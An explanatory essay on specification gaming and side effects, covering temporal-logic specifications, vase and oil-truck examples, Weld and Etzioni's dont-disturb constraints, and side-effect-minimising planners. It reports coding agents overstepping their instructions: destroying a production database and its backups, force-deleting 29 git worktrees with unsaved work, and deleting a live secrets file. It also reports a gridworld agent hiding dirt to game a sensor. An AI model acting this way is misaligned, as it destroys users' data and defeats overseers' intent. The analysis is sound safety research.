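# How agents satisfy formal rules and still miss what the rules were for

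## What a logical specification says and what it cannot see

A formal specification is a statement of what a machine must and must not do, written in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Computer scientists first used such statements to find errors in hardware and software. The most widely used family of specification languages is temporal logic, which adds operators about time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary logic. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed using it to specify programs. Engineers have since applied it to robots and driverless vehicles, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work. The newest use is for language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses a sequence of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of such agents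 and found that temporal logic dominates the work on specifying what they may do.

The specifier is the person or group who writes the rule. The specifier's intent is what they wanted, including any restrictions they would have added had they thought of them. A machine can satisfy the rule and defeat the intent without malice or a bug. The specifier builds every formula from a fixed set of basic statements, and a feature of the world that those statements don't describe makes no difference to whether the formula is true.

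### States, labels and formulas

A state is a full description, at one moment, of the part of the world that the engineers have modelled. For a delivery robot in an apartment building, the state covers the robot's position, the parcel, the people in the hallway and the condition of the furniture. An atomic proposition is a basic true-or-false statement about the current state, such as "the traffic light is green", an example from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues. "The light is green or red" is not atomic, because its truth depends on two simpler statements. A specification's vocabulary is the set of atomic propositions it may use.

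The labelling function connects the two by mapping each state to its label, the set of propositions that are true there. If *AP* is the vocabulary and *S* is the set of states, the function is *L*: *S* → 2^*AP*, where 2^*AP* is the set of all subsets of *AP*. A behaviour is a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and its trace is the corresponding sequence of labels *L*(*s*₀), *L*(*s*₁), *L*(*s*₂) and so on.

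Someone has to supply this labelling function, usually by writing it by hand. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, describe a warehouse robot for which the single proposition "has reached the right object" depends on three tests: the distance to the object is below some threshold, the object's identifier is H123, and its weight is under 10. An engineer would have to code the distance test and a look-up in an inventory database before any formula could mention the event. Olivieri and colleagues complain that most research treats the labelling function as a black box, and that this invites errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret.

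Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions with the usual connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if … then") and four operators about time.

| Operator | True at a given step when | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| always (G) | the statement holds now and at every later step | G ¬hit: the robot never hits a person |
| eventually (F) | the statement holds now or at some later step | F delivered: the parcel arrives sooner or later |
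| next (X) | the statement holds one step from now | X stopped: the robot is at a standstill at the next step |
| until (U) | the second statement holds now or later, and the first holds at every step before that | holding U delivered: the robot keeps hold of the parcel up to delivery, and delivery does happen |

In LTL, "holding until delivered" requires that the delivery eventually happen, so a robot that holds its parcel forever has not satisfied it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people read and write LTL, found that half of one class of students misread "until" on this point.

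### Two routes past a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of what a rule leaves out. A robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper points out that someone who specifies an objective about one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same point in terms of implicit constraints. Someone who asks for the box to be moved also wants the furniture unscratched and the people in the room unharmed, but does not think to mention it.

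The example carries over to logic with little change. Suppose that the delivery robot's vocabulary has two propositions, *delivered* and *hit*, and that its specification is

F delivered ∧ G ¬hit

or in words, "eventually deliver the parcel, and never hit a person". Two routes lead to the door. One takes 8 steps and breaks a vase on the way. The other takes 12 steps and goes around it. Both deliver the parcel and neither touches anyone, so both satisfy the formula. A shortest-path planner, which looks for the satisfying route with the fewest steps, returns the first.

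No LTL formula over the same two propositions can do better, because two behaviours with the same label at every step satisfy exactly the same LTL formulas.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. An atomic proposition is true of a behaviour exactly when it belongs to the first label, and the two behaviours have the same first label. Whether "not φ" or "φ or ψ" is true depends only on whether its parts are true. "Next φ" and "φ until ψ" depend on whether φ and ψ hold from particular steps onward, and the labels of the two behaviours agree from every step onward. "Always" and "eventually" are defined using "until" and "not". So no formula is true of one behaviour and false of the other.

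The 8-step and 12-step routes have slightly different labels, since *delivered* becomes true four steps earlier on the first. Requiring that no delivery occur before step 12 would exclude the 8-step route but would not prevent the damage, because the robot could stand still for four steps and then take the same route through the vase. Its label would then be empty for twelve steps and {delivered} from then on, exactly as on the careful route, so every formula that permits the careful route also permits this behaviour.

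The same argument applies beyond LTL to any device that receives only the labels, including reward machines. These are small automata that many researchers use to turn a sequence of labels into rewards.

Counting states gives some idea of how much a label leaves open. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe the apartment building, and the vocabulary names 5 of them. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states but only 2⁵ = 32 labels, so each label covers 2¹⁵ = 32,768 states. Each feature added to the vocabulary halves that number, but a label picks out a single state only if the vocabulary names all 20 features, and a real building has more than 20.

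Most of those 32,768 states differ in ways that nobody cares about. Specifiers leave these differences out deliberately, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues recommend, because a computer can analyse a description that captures only the essential aspects of a system. This causes problems when the specifier misjudges what is essential.

### Why optimisation makes an omission costly

The planner breaks the vase every time because it takes the shortest route that satisfies the formula, and going through the vase saves four steps. If it picked at random among the routes that satisfy the formula, the vase would sometimes survive. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that an optimising agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task.

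Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this into a theorem. Their model uses numbers instead of true-or-false features. A state consists of *L* attributes, each with a minimum value, and a person values all of them. The person's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Limited resources are represented by a constraint function *C*, which also rises with every attribute, and only states where *C* is zero or less are possible. The robot receives a proxy for the person's utility that omits at least one attribute and rises with each of the others. It then raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

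Their first theorem is that if the state converges, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor in the limit. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the slack to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have finished.

An attribute at its floor is disastrous only under certain conditions, which the second theorem gives. Suppose that for every utility level *u*, the possible states with utility at least *u* form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough push in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Then for any level *u*, however low, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's floor lies below it, completely optimising the proxy leaves the person with utility no higher than *u*. The converse also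 holds, so if the compactness condition fails, at least one proxy escapes the guarantee.

For example, suppose an agent divides 12 units among three goods, and utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. The proxy includes only the first two goods.

| Amounts of the three goods | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
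| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The first row is the true optimum. If the third good has a floor of 0.01, a robot that maximises the proxy ends at the last row, with about 6 units of each good it knows about. The step from the second row to the third is the telling one: the proxy gains 0.17 and the person loses 4.43. A floor of 1 would have stopped the robot at the second row, where the damage is modest, and this is why the theorem needs a low floor. (The example meets the theorem's conditions if one takes the logarithms of the amounts as the attributes.)

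The theorem concerns a score that can keep rising, so it does not directly apply to a formula that is simply true or false. It still applies loosely wherever a planner is minimising something, such as time or energy, and can do so by sacrificing a feature outside the vocabulary. The omission matters only when that feature competes with what the planner is minimising. If the vase had stood in another room, leaving it out would have done no harm, and a specifier could have run the robot for years without noticing the gap.

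### What logic does prevent

Temporal logic is still a reasonable choice despite these limits, and some researchers adopt it because they expect it to reduce gaming. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and it is difficult to design a reward function that captures what the designer meant. Behaviour that scores well may therefore not be what the user intended, a failure called specification gaming. Sun and Shoukry's *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) states the robot's mission in temporal logic for this reason.

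They have a point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the short route hits a person instead of a vase, and the designer has set the reward at 100 for delivery, minus 1 per step and minus 3 per collision. The 8-step route earns 100 − 8 − 3 = 89 and the 12-step route earns 100 − 12 = 88, so the robot takes the short route and hits the person. The designer chose a bad penalty, which is easy to do when a reward has many competing terms. The rule "Never hit a person" needs no penalty, so no amount of time saved can outweigh a violation, and this class of mistakes disappears. But if the vase is outside the formula's vocabulary, the formula protects it no better than the reward did.

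A sensible compromise is to combine logical rules with a reward. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) put the non-negotiable rules into temporal logic and compute a strategy that keeps open many, sometimes all, of the ways to satisfy them. A learning algorithm then chooses among those ways according to a reward that is unknown in advance and may come from a human operator. The reward can reflect considerations the designers missed, so an operator who sees the vase break can object. The rule about people stays in force whatever the operator prefers.

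Formal rules can also expose a conflict before a machine encounters it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two handbooks for drivers in Singapore. One advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. A driver cannot obey both when a car is badly parked on a narrow road.

The claim that people can tell whether a formula is right by reading it has much weaker support. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a grid-based game of capture the flag and a set of temporal-logic constraints, and asked whether every plan that met the constraints would win. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They leaned toward approval, so they did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a loss. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat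 better but tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people. These findings matter particularly for omissions, because a reader who struggles to judge the clauses that are present has little chance of noticing one that is missing.

### Three faults

When an agent satisfies its specification and defeats the intent, at least one of three things has gone wrong.

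A *vocabulary gap* is a feature that matters to the specifier and has no symbol in the specification. The vase is the plain case.

In a *labelling error*, the symbol exists but the labelling function or its sensor gets the truth value wrong. A robot that fails to register a collision behind a cardboard box would report ¬hit at every step and pass the check. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a similar error in a small experiment that used a reward instead of a formula. A simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells could vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or throw a rug over it. The reward was based on a sensor's count of clean cells, which included covered ones. After 500 practice episodes, the agent scored 23 out of a possible 24. It had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

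A *formula error* occurs when the symbols exist and their truth values are right, but the formula permits something unwanted. If the specifier writes "F delivered ∧ ¬hit" and forgets the "always", "¬hit" applies only to the first moment, so the robot can hit someone at step two. Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate English sentences into LTL in three rounds of a survey. Students got 47% of the answers wrong in two of the rounds, and researchers with prior exposure to LTL got 28% wrong in the third. A missing "always" was the most frequent mistake.

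Language models also make mistakes when they write formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models and collected 450 formulas. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on the first try 83% of the time, and the worst 63%. Newer models have since replaced several of the six. The most common fault, with 32 instances, was leaving out part of the requirement. Badly formed propositions came next with 29, and 23 formulas could be true even when the system had violated the requirement. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. The models often wrote that the override is permitted if neither condition holds. An "if … then" statement counts as true when its "if" part is false, so this formula doesn't restrict the override when one of the conditions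 holds. The six models averaged 17% on their first try at that requirement.

Rewards can have a similar fault. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about a proxy that omits nothing from the real goal and attaches a large reward to it, but misplaces a little value by also rewarding a stepping stone on the way there. The agent can get more reward on average by staying at the stepping stone forever, because reaching the goal commits it to a very long spell in a state with little reward.

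The three faults are not always easy to tell apart. One could say that Osei's robot had a symbol for "clean" that the sensor misjudged, or that it had a correct symbol for "no dirt visible" and none for "dirt removed". Which description fits depends on what the specifier meant the symbol to stand for. The distinction is still useful because repairing one fault usually doesn't fix the others. A better camera won't protect the vase if no proposition mentions vases, and adding that proposition won't help if the specifier forgets to write "always" in front of it.

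### Three fixes

*Vocabulary expansion* means adding symbols so that the specification can mention more features. With a proposition *broken* and the clause G ¬broken, the planner takes the 12-step route. Amodei and colleagues anticipated this remedy but doubted that it would be enough, because a robot can do damage other than breaking a vase. It might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption. Osei tried the equivalent remedy for rewards, a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still on board. The retrained agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four patches. However, it had also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. Osei could also name both tricks only because the environment contained no others.

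A *learned predicate* is a symbol whose truth value comes from a trained model instead of a hand-written test. A single symbol for "something is damaged", backed by a vision model, might cover the vase, the socket and the walls. But the specification then depends on the model's output, so fixing a gap in the vocabulary can introduce labelling errors.

A *conservative default* is what an agent does about matters the specification leaves open, such as leaving things unchanged, asking, stopping or refusing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that leaving things unchanged works in their model. If the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy equals the person's utility with those values fixed, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They expect such a robot to be hard to build, because it would have to avoid disturbing many attributes that nobody has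 written down.

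## A software agent that frees disk space by deleting files

An agent is much easier to build if it only has to protect things someone has written down. Weld and Etzioni worked out how to do this for a planner, a program that assembles a sequence of actions to reach a goal, in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994). They began with two invented stories. In the first, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, then leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the second, a user tells a "softbot", a software agent that acts by issuing commands on a computer, to bring disk use below 90%. The softbot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers) without first backing them up to tape.

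The order can be written as the formula "eventually, disk use is below 90%", whose vocabulary has one proposition. On a 1,000-megabyte disk with 940 megabytes in use, deleting 50 megabytes of either temporary files or unpublished papers satisfies the formula. This is the same kind of vocabulary gap as in the vase example.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a full model of harm. With a numerical utility function, the agent would have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. With a general temporal logic, it could prove each action harmless before taking it, but they judged such proofs computationally intractable. They settled for a weaker language whose statements an ordinary planner could check quickly.

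### Dont-disturb and restore

The language has two kinds of constraint. The stronger, *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent to make a listed condition false where it was true at the start. Let *W*₀ describe the world when the agent receives its order, and *W*₁ to *W*ₙ describe it after each of the plan's *n* actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every step *i* and every way θ of filling in the variables in *C*,

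if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ then *W*ᵢ ⊨ *C*θ

where ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. For the softbot, Weld and Etzioni propose

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

or in words, "every file is on tape or still exists". Because *f* can stand for any file, one line covers the whole disk.

In linear temporal logic this amounts to *C* → G *C* for each file, which is weaker than G *C*. The difference matters when a condition is already false. Suppose the specifier wants all of one user's files closed to other readers, and one is already open. "Always closed" fails before the agent does anything, whereas dont-disturb only forbids opening more of them. Dont-disturb constraints never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. The agent may delete temporary files that it created during the task, because they were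 neither files nor on tape at the start.

The weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only at the end. If *C*θ held in *W*₀, it must also hold in *W*ₙ unless the user's goal entails that it be false. An agent with restore(compressed(*f*)) can decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again. A similar constraint that the road be clear would make the pothole robot move its steamroller off the road when it finishes.

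Dont-disturb outranks the user's goal, and the goal outranks restore. The softbot should therefore refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable papers, but it should carry out an order even if that means leaving a file unpacked.

The planner handles restore in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up actions, giving up on any clean-up it cannot achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess, because if the planner chooses a safe action whose mess cannot be cleaned up, it doesn't go back and try another safe action that would also reach the goal. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they examined, which they attribute to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible. Deleting the only copy of a file cannot be undone, so it needs the stronger constraint.

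### Four responses to a threatened violation

Suppose the planner considers adding the Unix command rm paper.tex, which deletes the file paper.tex. The command's description lists the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file). Before adding any action, the planner works out when each of the action's effects would clash with each constraint. An effect ¬*P* clashes with the constraint *P* ∨ *Q* exactly when *Q* is false. Here *Q* is written.to.tape(paper.tex), so the deletion is harmful if the paper is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses.

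| Response | What the planner does | For paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Adds the action, because its effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, since the file exists at the start |
| Confront | If the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, adds the goal of making that condition false before the action | Unavailable, since rm deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | Adds the goal of making the clash false by the time the action is complete | Available: copy the file to tape first |
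| Refuse | Leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal | Available |

Confronting would suit a command that moves a file and overwrites any file that already has the new name, because the planner could make sure the name is free. With `rm paper.tex`, the planner must archive the file first or refuse to delete it. If it refuses, it can look for other files to delete. It rejects the whole order only if no safe plan gets disk use below 90%.

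Comparing one action with the constraints is fast, taking time O(*ec*), where *e* is the number of effects in the action's description and *c* is the number of basic conditions in the constraints. An action with 3 effects and a list of 50 two-part constraints would need about 300 comparisons. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial description, confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition, and refusing takes constant time. Evading takes as long as working out what must be true before the action. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusals leave fewer plans to consider, which may speed up the planner, but they may also make it search much longer for a safe plan, or search forever.

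### What the constraint leaves unprotected

The constraint on files is broad, but it protects only their existence. A softbot could empty paper.tex without deleting it. Disk use would fall, isa(paper.tex, file) would stay true, and the planner would detect no violation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved unwanted writes, such as emptying files or replacing their contents with stubs, and 39% involved deletions. A specifier could add constraints on a file's contents and on who may read it, but would still have to think of each constraint needed.

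Weld and Etzioni's planner also needs a complete and correct description of the initial state and of every action's effects. Given these descriptions, it has an advantage over many current safeguards, which look for forbidden commands. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports of filters failing because they inspected a command's text instead of its effect. An agent that cannot use rm can delete the same file with a line of Python. The 1994 planner would treat the two commands alike because their descriptions list the same effect. But nobody can write such a description in advance for a command that runs an arbitrary script.

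Another assumption is that nobody else changes anything. If the user adds a paragraph to paper.tex after the softbot has copied it to tape, the copy is out of date, but the planner still treats the file as archived and deletes it.

Even if nothing outside the plan changes, the condition "written to tape" can be true of a tape that nobody can read. The planner treats the condition as true because the description of the copying command lists it as an effect, and no step in the plan reads the tape back. In a similar modern case, from the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent copied a folder and then deleted the originals. It had copied only empty placeholders for documents in Apple's iCloud storage, and the user lost 110 legal documents. If the symbol for the condition means "a usable copy exists", this is a labelling error. If it means "the copying command has run", the label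 is right, but the vocabulary has no symbol for being able to recover the file.

Testing the backup would help under either reading. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, began testing his after an accident in February 2026, which he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He had asked the coding agent Claude Code to delete only some duplicate cloud resources. Working from the wrong record of what it had created, the agent destroyed a database holding two and a half years of coursework. It also destroyed the automatic backups Grigorev was counting on. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later. A program now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a query on it.

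Weld and Etzioni acknowledged much of this. They did not claim that their constraints were the right way to represent harm, and they asked whether an agent could weigh one harm against another without computationally demanding decision-theoretic methods. Dont-disturb cannot weigh harms, so without a working tape drive it protects a worthless log file as absolutely as a thesis. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to relax the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

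### Clean-up requests in 2026

*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) gives an unusually exact account of a clean-up that went wrong, including the words exchanged and the commands. Git records the history of a software project, and a worktree is a separate working folder for one task. Gaubert, a developer, had about 30 worktrees, several containing work not yet saved to the project's history. He asked Claude Code to remove one whose folder was already gone. The agent did so, then offered to remove "the ones you don't need anymore". He replied, "Yeah go ahead." The agent ran a loop that removed all 29 remaining worktrees, along with the unsaved work.

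Gaubert had accepted an offer to remove only the worktrees he no longer needed, but the agent removed every one without checking. Although nobody had forbidden it to delete unsaved work, it broke the one limit the conversation had set. Gaubert's view that the agent took his words literally is therefore too generous. It mainly exceeded its instructions, whereas the softbot did exactly what its order required. Grigorev's agent also exceeded its instructions, but because it had the wrong record.

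Git won't remove a worktree containing unsaved changes unless the command includes `--force`, a safeguard that closely resembles dont-disturb with the "refuse" response. The agent had used `--force` for the first removal, where Gaubert says it was needed, and kept using it in the loop. Weld and Etzioni's constraint has no such override, since it takes priority even over a direct order.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a controlled test that is closer to the softbot case. They gave four agents an informal request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish and two were project files. The fifth, .env.old, looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it. The request set no explicit limit protecting the file, so these agents could follow its wording and still destroy something the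 user needed.

Qu and colleagues then measured how much an explicit limit helps. They built 500 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt contained a block stating what the user had authorised. On paired scenarios, Claude Code exceeded its authorisation in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. Removing the block also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model that they compared across agents. This is good evidence for writing limits down, but the block specifies what the agent may touch, so it protects files that nobody thought of, which a dont-disturb list does not.

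It is less clear how often agents overstep in ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026) reports out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks, but its method deliberately favoured scenarios that tended to provoke such actions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases.

A language model also follows written limits less reliably than a planner does. The 1994 planner checks every action against every constraint and cannot skip the check. Zhong and colleagues found agents failing to follow explicit instructions in 56 of the 290 reports, sometimes because the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text during a long session. One response is to move the check outside the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that compares proposed actions with more than twenty default block rules,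 including one against mass deletion of cloud storage. The company designed the system partly around its own incidents, such as one in which an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on a shared server.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that takes an approach closer to archiving everything first. It holds all of an agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the original files untouched until the user commits the changes. It needs no list of valuable files. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still staged for the user to review. Staging can't undo an agent's access to a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before allowing access to sensitive locations. Staging also suits the softbot's task poorly, because a staged deletion frees no disk space. To get disk use below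 90%, the user has to commit the deletions, and paper.tex survives only if the user notices it among them.

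## A planned route that spills oil, and the rule of changing as little as possible

A list of protected conditions covers only what its author thought to write down. A planner can do without the list if it chooses the plan that reaches the goal with the fewest other changes. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) develops this rule and two alternatives that count harm to others instead of changes.

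The main example is a leaking robot truck on a grid shared with a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal is to be at the factory. It leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals cannot enter an oily cell. The beaver may later want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, its trail cuts the animals off from all three. The truck can clean up to three cells, but its goal gives it no reason to.

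The truck's model has symbols for oil, and its action descriptions list the spill as an effect. Whoever wrote the goal could have required clean cells but didn't, so strictly speaking the error is in the formula and not a gap in the vocabulary. Because the symbols already exist, software can search them for changes that nobody requested.

### Three things to minimise

Klassen and colleagues use STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. A state is the set of facts that are true, and every other fact counts as false. An action has three lists: the facts it needs, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and all other facts may take any value. If *I* is the initial state, *G* the goal and *s* the final state, the number of side effects is

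|*s* \ (*I* ∪ *G*)| + |*I* \ *s*|

or in words, the facts that became true without the goal asking for them, plus the facts that stopped being true.

One objective is to make this number as small as possible. It does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

Another approach is to keep other agents' goals within reach. The planner receives a list of weighted goals, each paired with an agent that might pursue it, and minimises the total weight of the goals that their agents can no longer achieve. If the weights are the probabilities that each goal comes next, the resulting plan gives whoever acts next the best chance of success. The weights can also represent importance, since people may value having an option they never use.

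The remaining objective protects the plans that others already have. An agent whose route is blocked may be able to find another, but it has to notice the problem and plan again.

The truck cannot save all three animal goals. Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, note that this would take four cleaned cells. The choice of objective affects which cells the truck cleans:

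| What the truck does on its way | Animal goals blocked | Animal plans broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Clears a way to the tree and a way to the fountain | 1 | 2 |
| Clears the beaver's ways to the tree and the wood | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by the route it had planned.

### Turning each objective into costs

Many planners can already find the lowest-cost plan when actions have costs, so Klassen and colleagues convert each objective into a problem of that kind. To count changed facts, they add an action called *end*, which becomes available once the truck is at the factory and stops it from acting further. For every fact outside the goal, they also add two bookkeeping actions: one that costs 0 and requires the fact to have its original value, and one that costs 1 and requires it to have changed. The new goal is to perform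 one of the two for every such fact. If a cell was clean at the start and is oily at the end, only the action that costs 1 is available. The total cost therefore equals the number of side effects, so a planner that minimizes cost also minimizes side effects.

To protect existing plans, the conversion works backwards through each plan. Suppose that the facts in a set φ must hold after an action *a*. If *a* deletes any of them, this is impossible. Otherwise, the facts that must hold beforehand are

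(φ \ Add(*a*)) ∪ Pre(*a*)

that is, φ without whatever *a* adds, plus whatever *a* needs. Repeating this from the beaver's last step to its first gives the conditions under which the rest of its route would still work, chiefly that the cells ahead are free of oil. If any of these conditions holds when the truck has finished, the bookkeeping is free. If none does, the planner pays the weight of that plan.

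Protecting goals is harder, because the planner must find out whether the beaver has any route. The converted problem therefore includes the animals' actions. When the truck reaches the factory, a special action saves a copy of the state. The planner then looks for a way to get the beaver to the tree, restores the copy, looks for a way to get the beaver to the wood, and so on. Each failure adds the goal's weight to the plan's cost, while successes add nothing. For all three conversions, Klassen and colleagues prove that the lowest-cost plans begin with exactly the truck plans that minimise the chosen side effect.

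### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the truck problem and on nine others adapted from the International Planning Competition. Those nine came from three domains: *zenotravel* (aircraft carrying passengers), *floortile* (robots painting floor tiles) and *storage* (hoists moving crates). Across the ten problems there were 27 goals and 52 plans of other agents to protect. These are the totals, with the range of planning times per problem:

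| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Goals blocked | Plans broken | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 77 | 6 | 40 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Facts changed | 50 | 4 | 33 | 6.2–20.2 |
| Plans broken | not reported | not reported | 11 | 4.9–10.4 |
| Goals blocked | not reported | 1 | not reported | 14.1–97.2 |

The conversion itself took another 0.6 to 18.2 seconds.

Minimizing the number of changed facts did little for the animals. On the truck problem, it cut the number from 17 to 13, but all three animal goals stayed blocked. An oily cell counts as one change whether or not it lies on an animal's path, so the planner has no reason to favor cleaning the cells on those paths. In one floortile problem, minimizing changes reduced the number of changed facts from 6 to 2 but raised the number of blocked goals from 0 to 1.

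The other two objectives did much better, partly because each planner was scored on the same list of goals or plans it had been given. The results show that the conversions work, but not that anyone could write the right list for a real building or forest. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list could disrupt the environment further and block goals that nobody listed.

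The running times are a more serious concern than they look, because looking for unrequested changes is most useful when the model describes a great deal, which is also when this implementation is slowest. In one test, the researchers tripled the number of objects in a storage problem by adding irrelevant duplicates. The least-change plan still altered 10 facts, but finding it took 163.5 seconds instead of 7.0, and the conversion took 49.8 seconds instead of 0.9.

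### Six routes to an incomplete goal

When one person writes both the model and the goal by hand, the two usually fit together. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that this will change as software learns models from data, because the person who states the goal may know little about the model. The paper lists six ways in which a goal can be incomplete. The oil examples are additions based on the truck example.

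| Route | Example | Does the model predict the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The author doesn't realise the side effect can happen | Nobody thinks of the robot driving into a vase | Yes |
| 2. The author misunderstands what a symbol refers to | It is unclear how small an object must be to count as "small" | Usually |
| 3. The author doesn't know that a symbol exists | The model has symbols for oil, but the author has never seen them | Yes |
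| 4. The model has no symbol for the harm | The model describes the truck's position but not oil | No |
| 5. The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible | The model has symbols for oil, but its truck never leaks | No |
| 6. An untrained author expects the system to use common sense | Nobody tells the robot not to injure people | Usually |

Minimising side effects can help only when the model has the symbols it needs to predict the harm. If the oil symbols are deleted from the truck's model, every route to the factory changes only one fact outside the goal: the truck is no longer at its starting point. The model also predicts no trail that could block an animal, so it predicts no benefit from cleaning. All three objectives therefore rank the oily route as highly as any other.

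Klassen and McIlraith acknowledge this in their preliminary report. They observe that if a goal doesn't mention keeping the vase intact, the language may have no way to express that the vase is broken. A person who forgets about vases when writing the goal will probably also forget about them when choosing the symbols. Asking people which features the agent may change has the same limitation, because they can only be asked about features that are already in the model.

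Klassen, McIlraith and Muise put their hope in learned models with large vocabularies. They call for algorithms that learn more of an action's effects than any particular task requires, and expect safety methods to be inadequate without them. Their test problems don't show whether this would work, because they built the problems by hand and included the relevant facts. They also mention offering the user several different plans to choose from, which might avoid some harms the model cannot represent. Someone who knows that the truck leaks could reject a route past the beaver. Offering a choice takes human effort for every task, and it works only if the user recognises the danger.

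### What counts as one change

Even when the model includes every relevant symbol, the number of changes counted depends on how the modeller divides the world into facts. Suppose a robot can reach a door by two routes. One breaks a vase, which the model records as a single fact. The other disturbs dust on fifty floor tiles, each recorded as a separate fact. The first route has one side effect and the second has fifty, so the planner breaks the vase.

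A different modeller might use one fact for "the dust is disturbed" and 51 facts for the condition of the vase, one for each piece. The planner would then go through the dust. Both models describe the same room correctly.

A modeller can reverse the planner's ranking of two plans without changing anything about the world, unless one plan's changes include all of the other's. Suppose plan A changes *n* facts that plan B leaves alone, and plan B changes *m* facts that plan A leaves alone, with both numbers at least 1. If *n* is smaller than *m*, the planner chooses A. If the modeller then replaces one of A's *n* facts with *m* + 1 facts that always change together, A's count rises to *n* + *m*, which is more than *m*, and the planner chooses B.

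Klassen and McIlraith suggest giving some facts more weight than others, and use a broken vase as their example. In this case, a weight above 50 would save the vase. But someone then has to identify the vase as valuable in advance, which is close to the work the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

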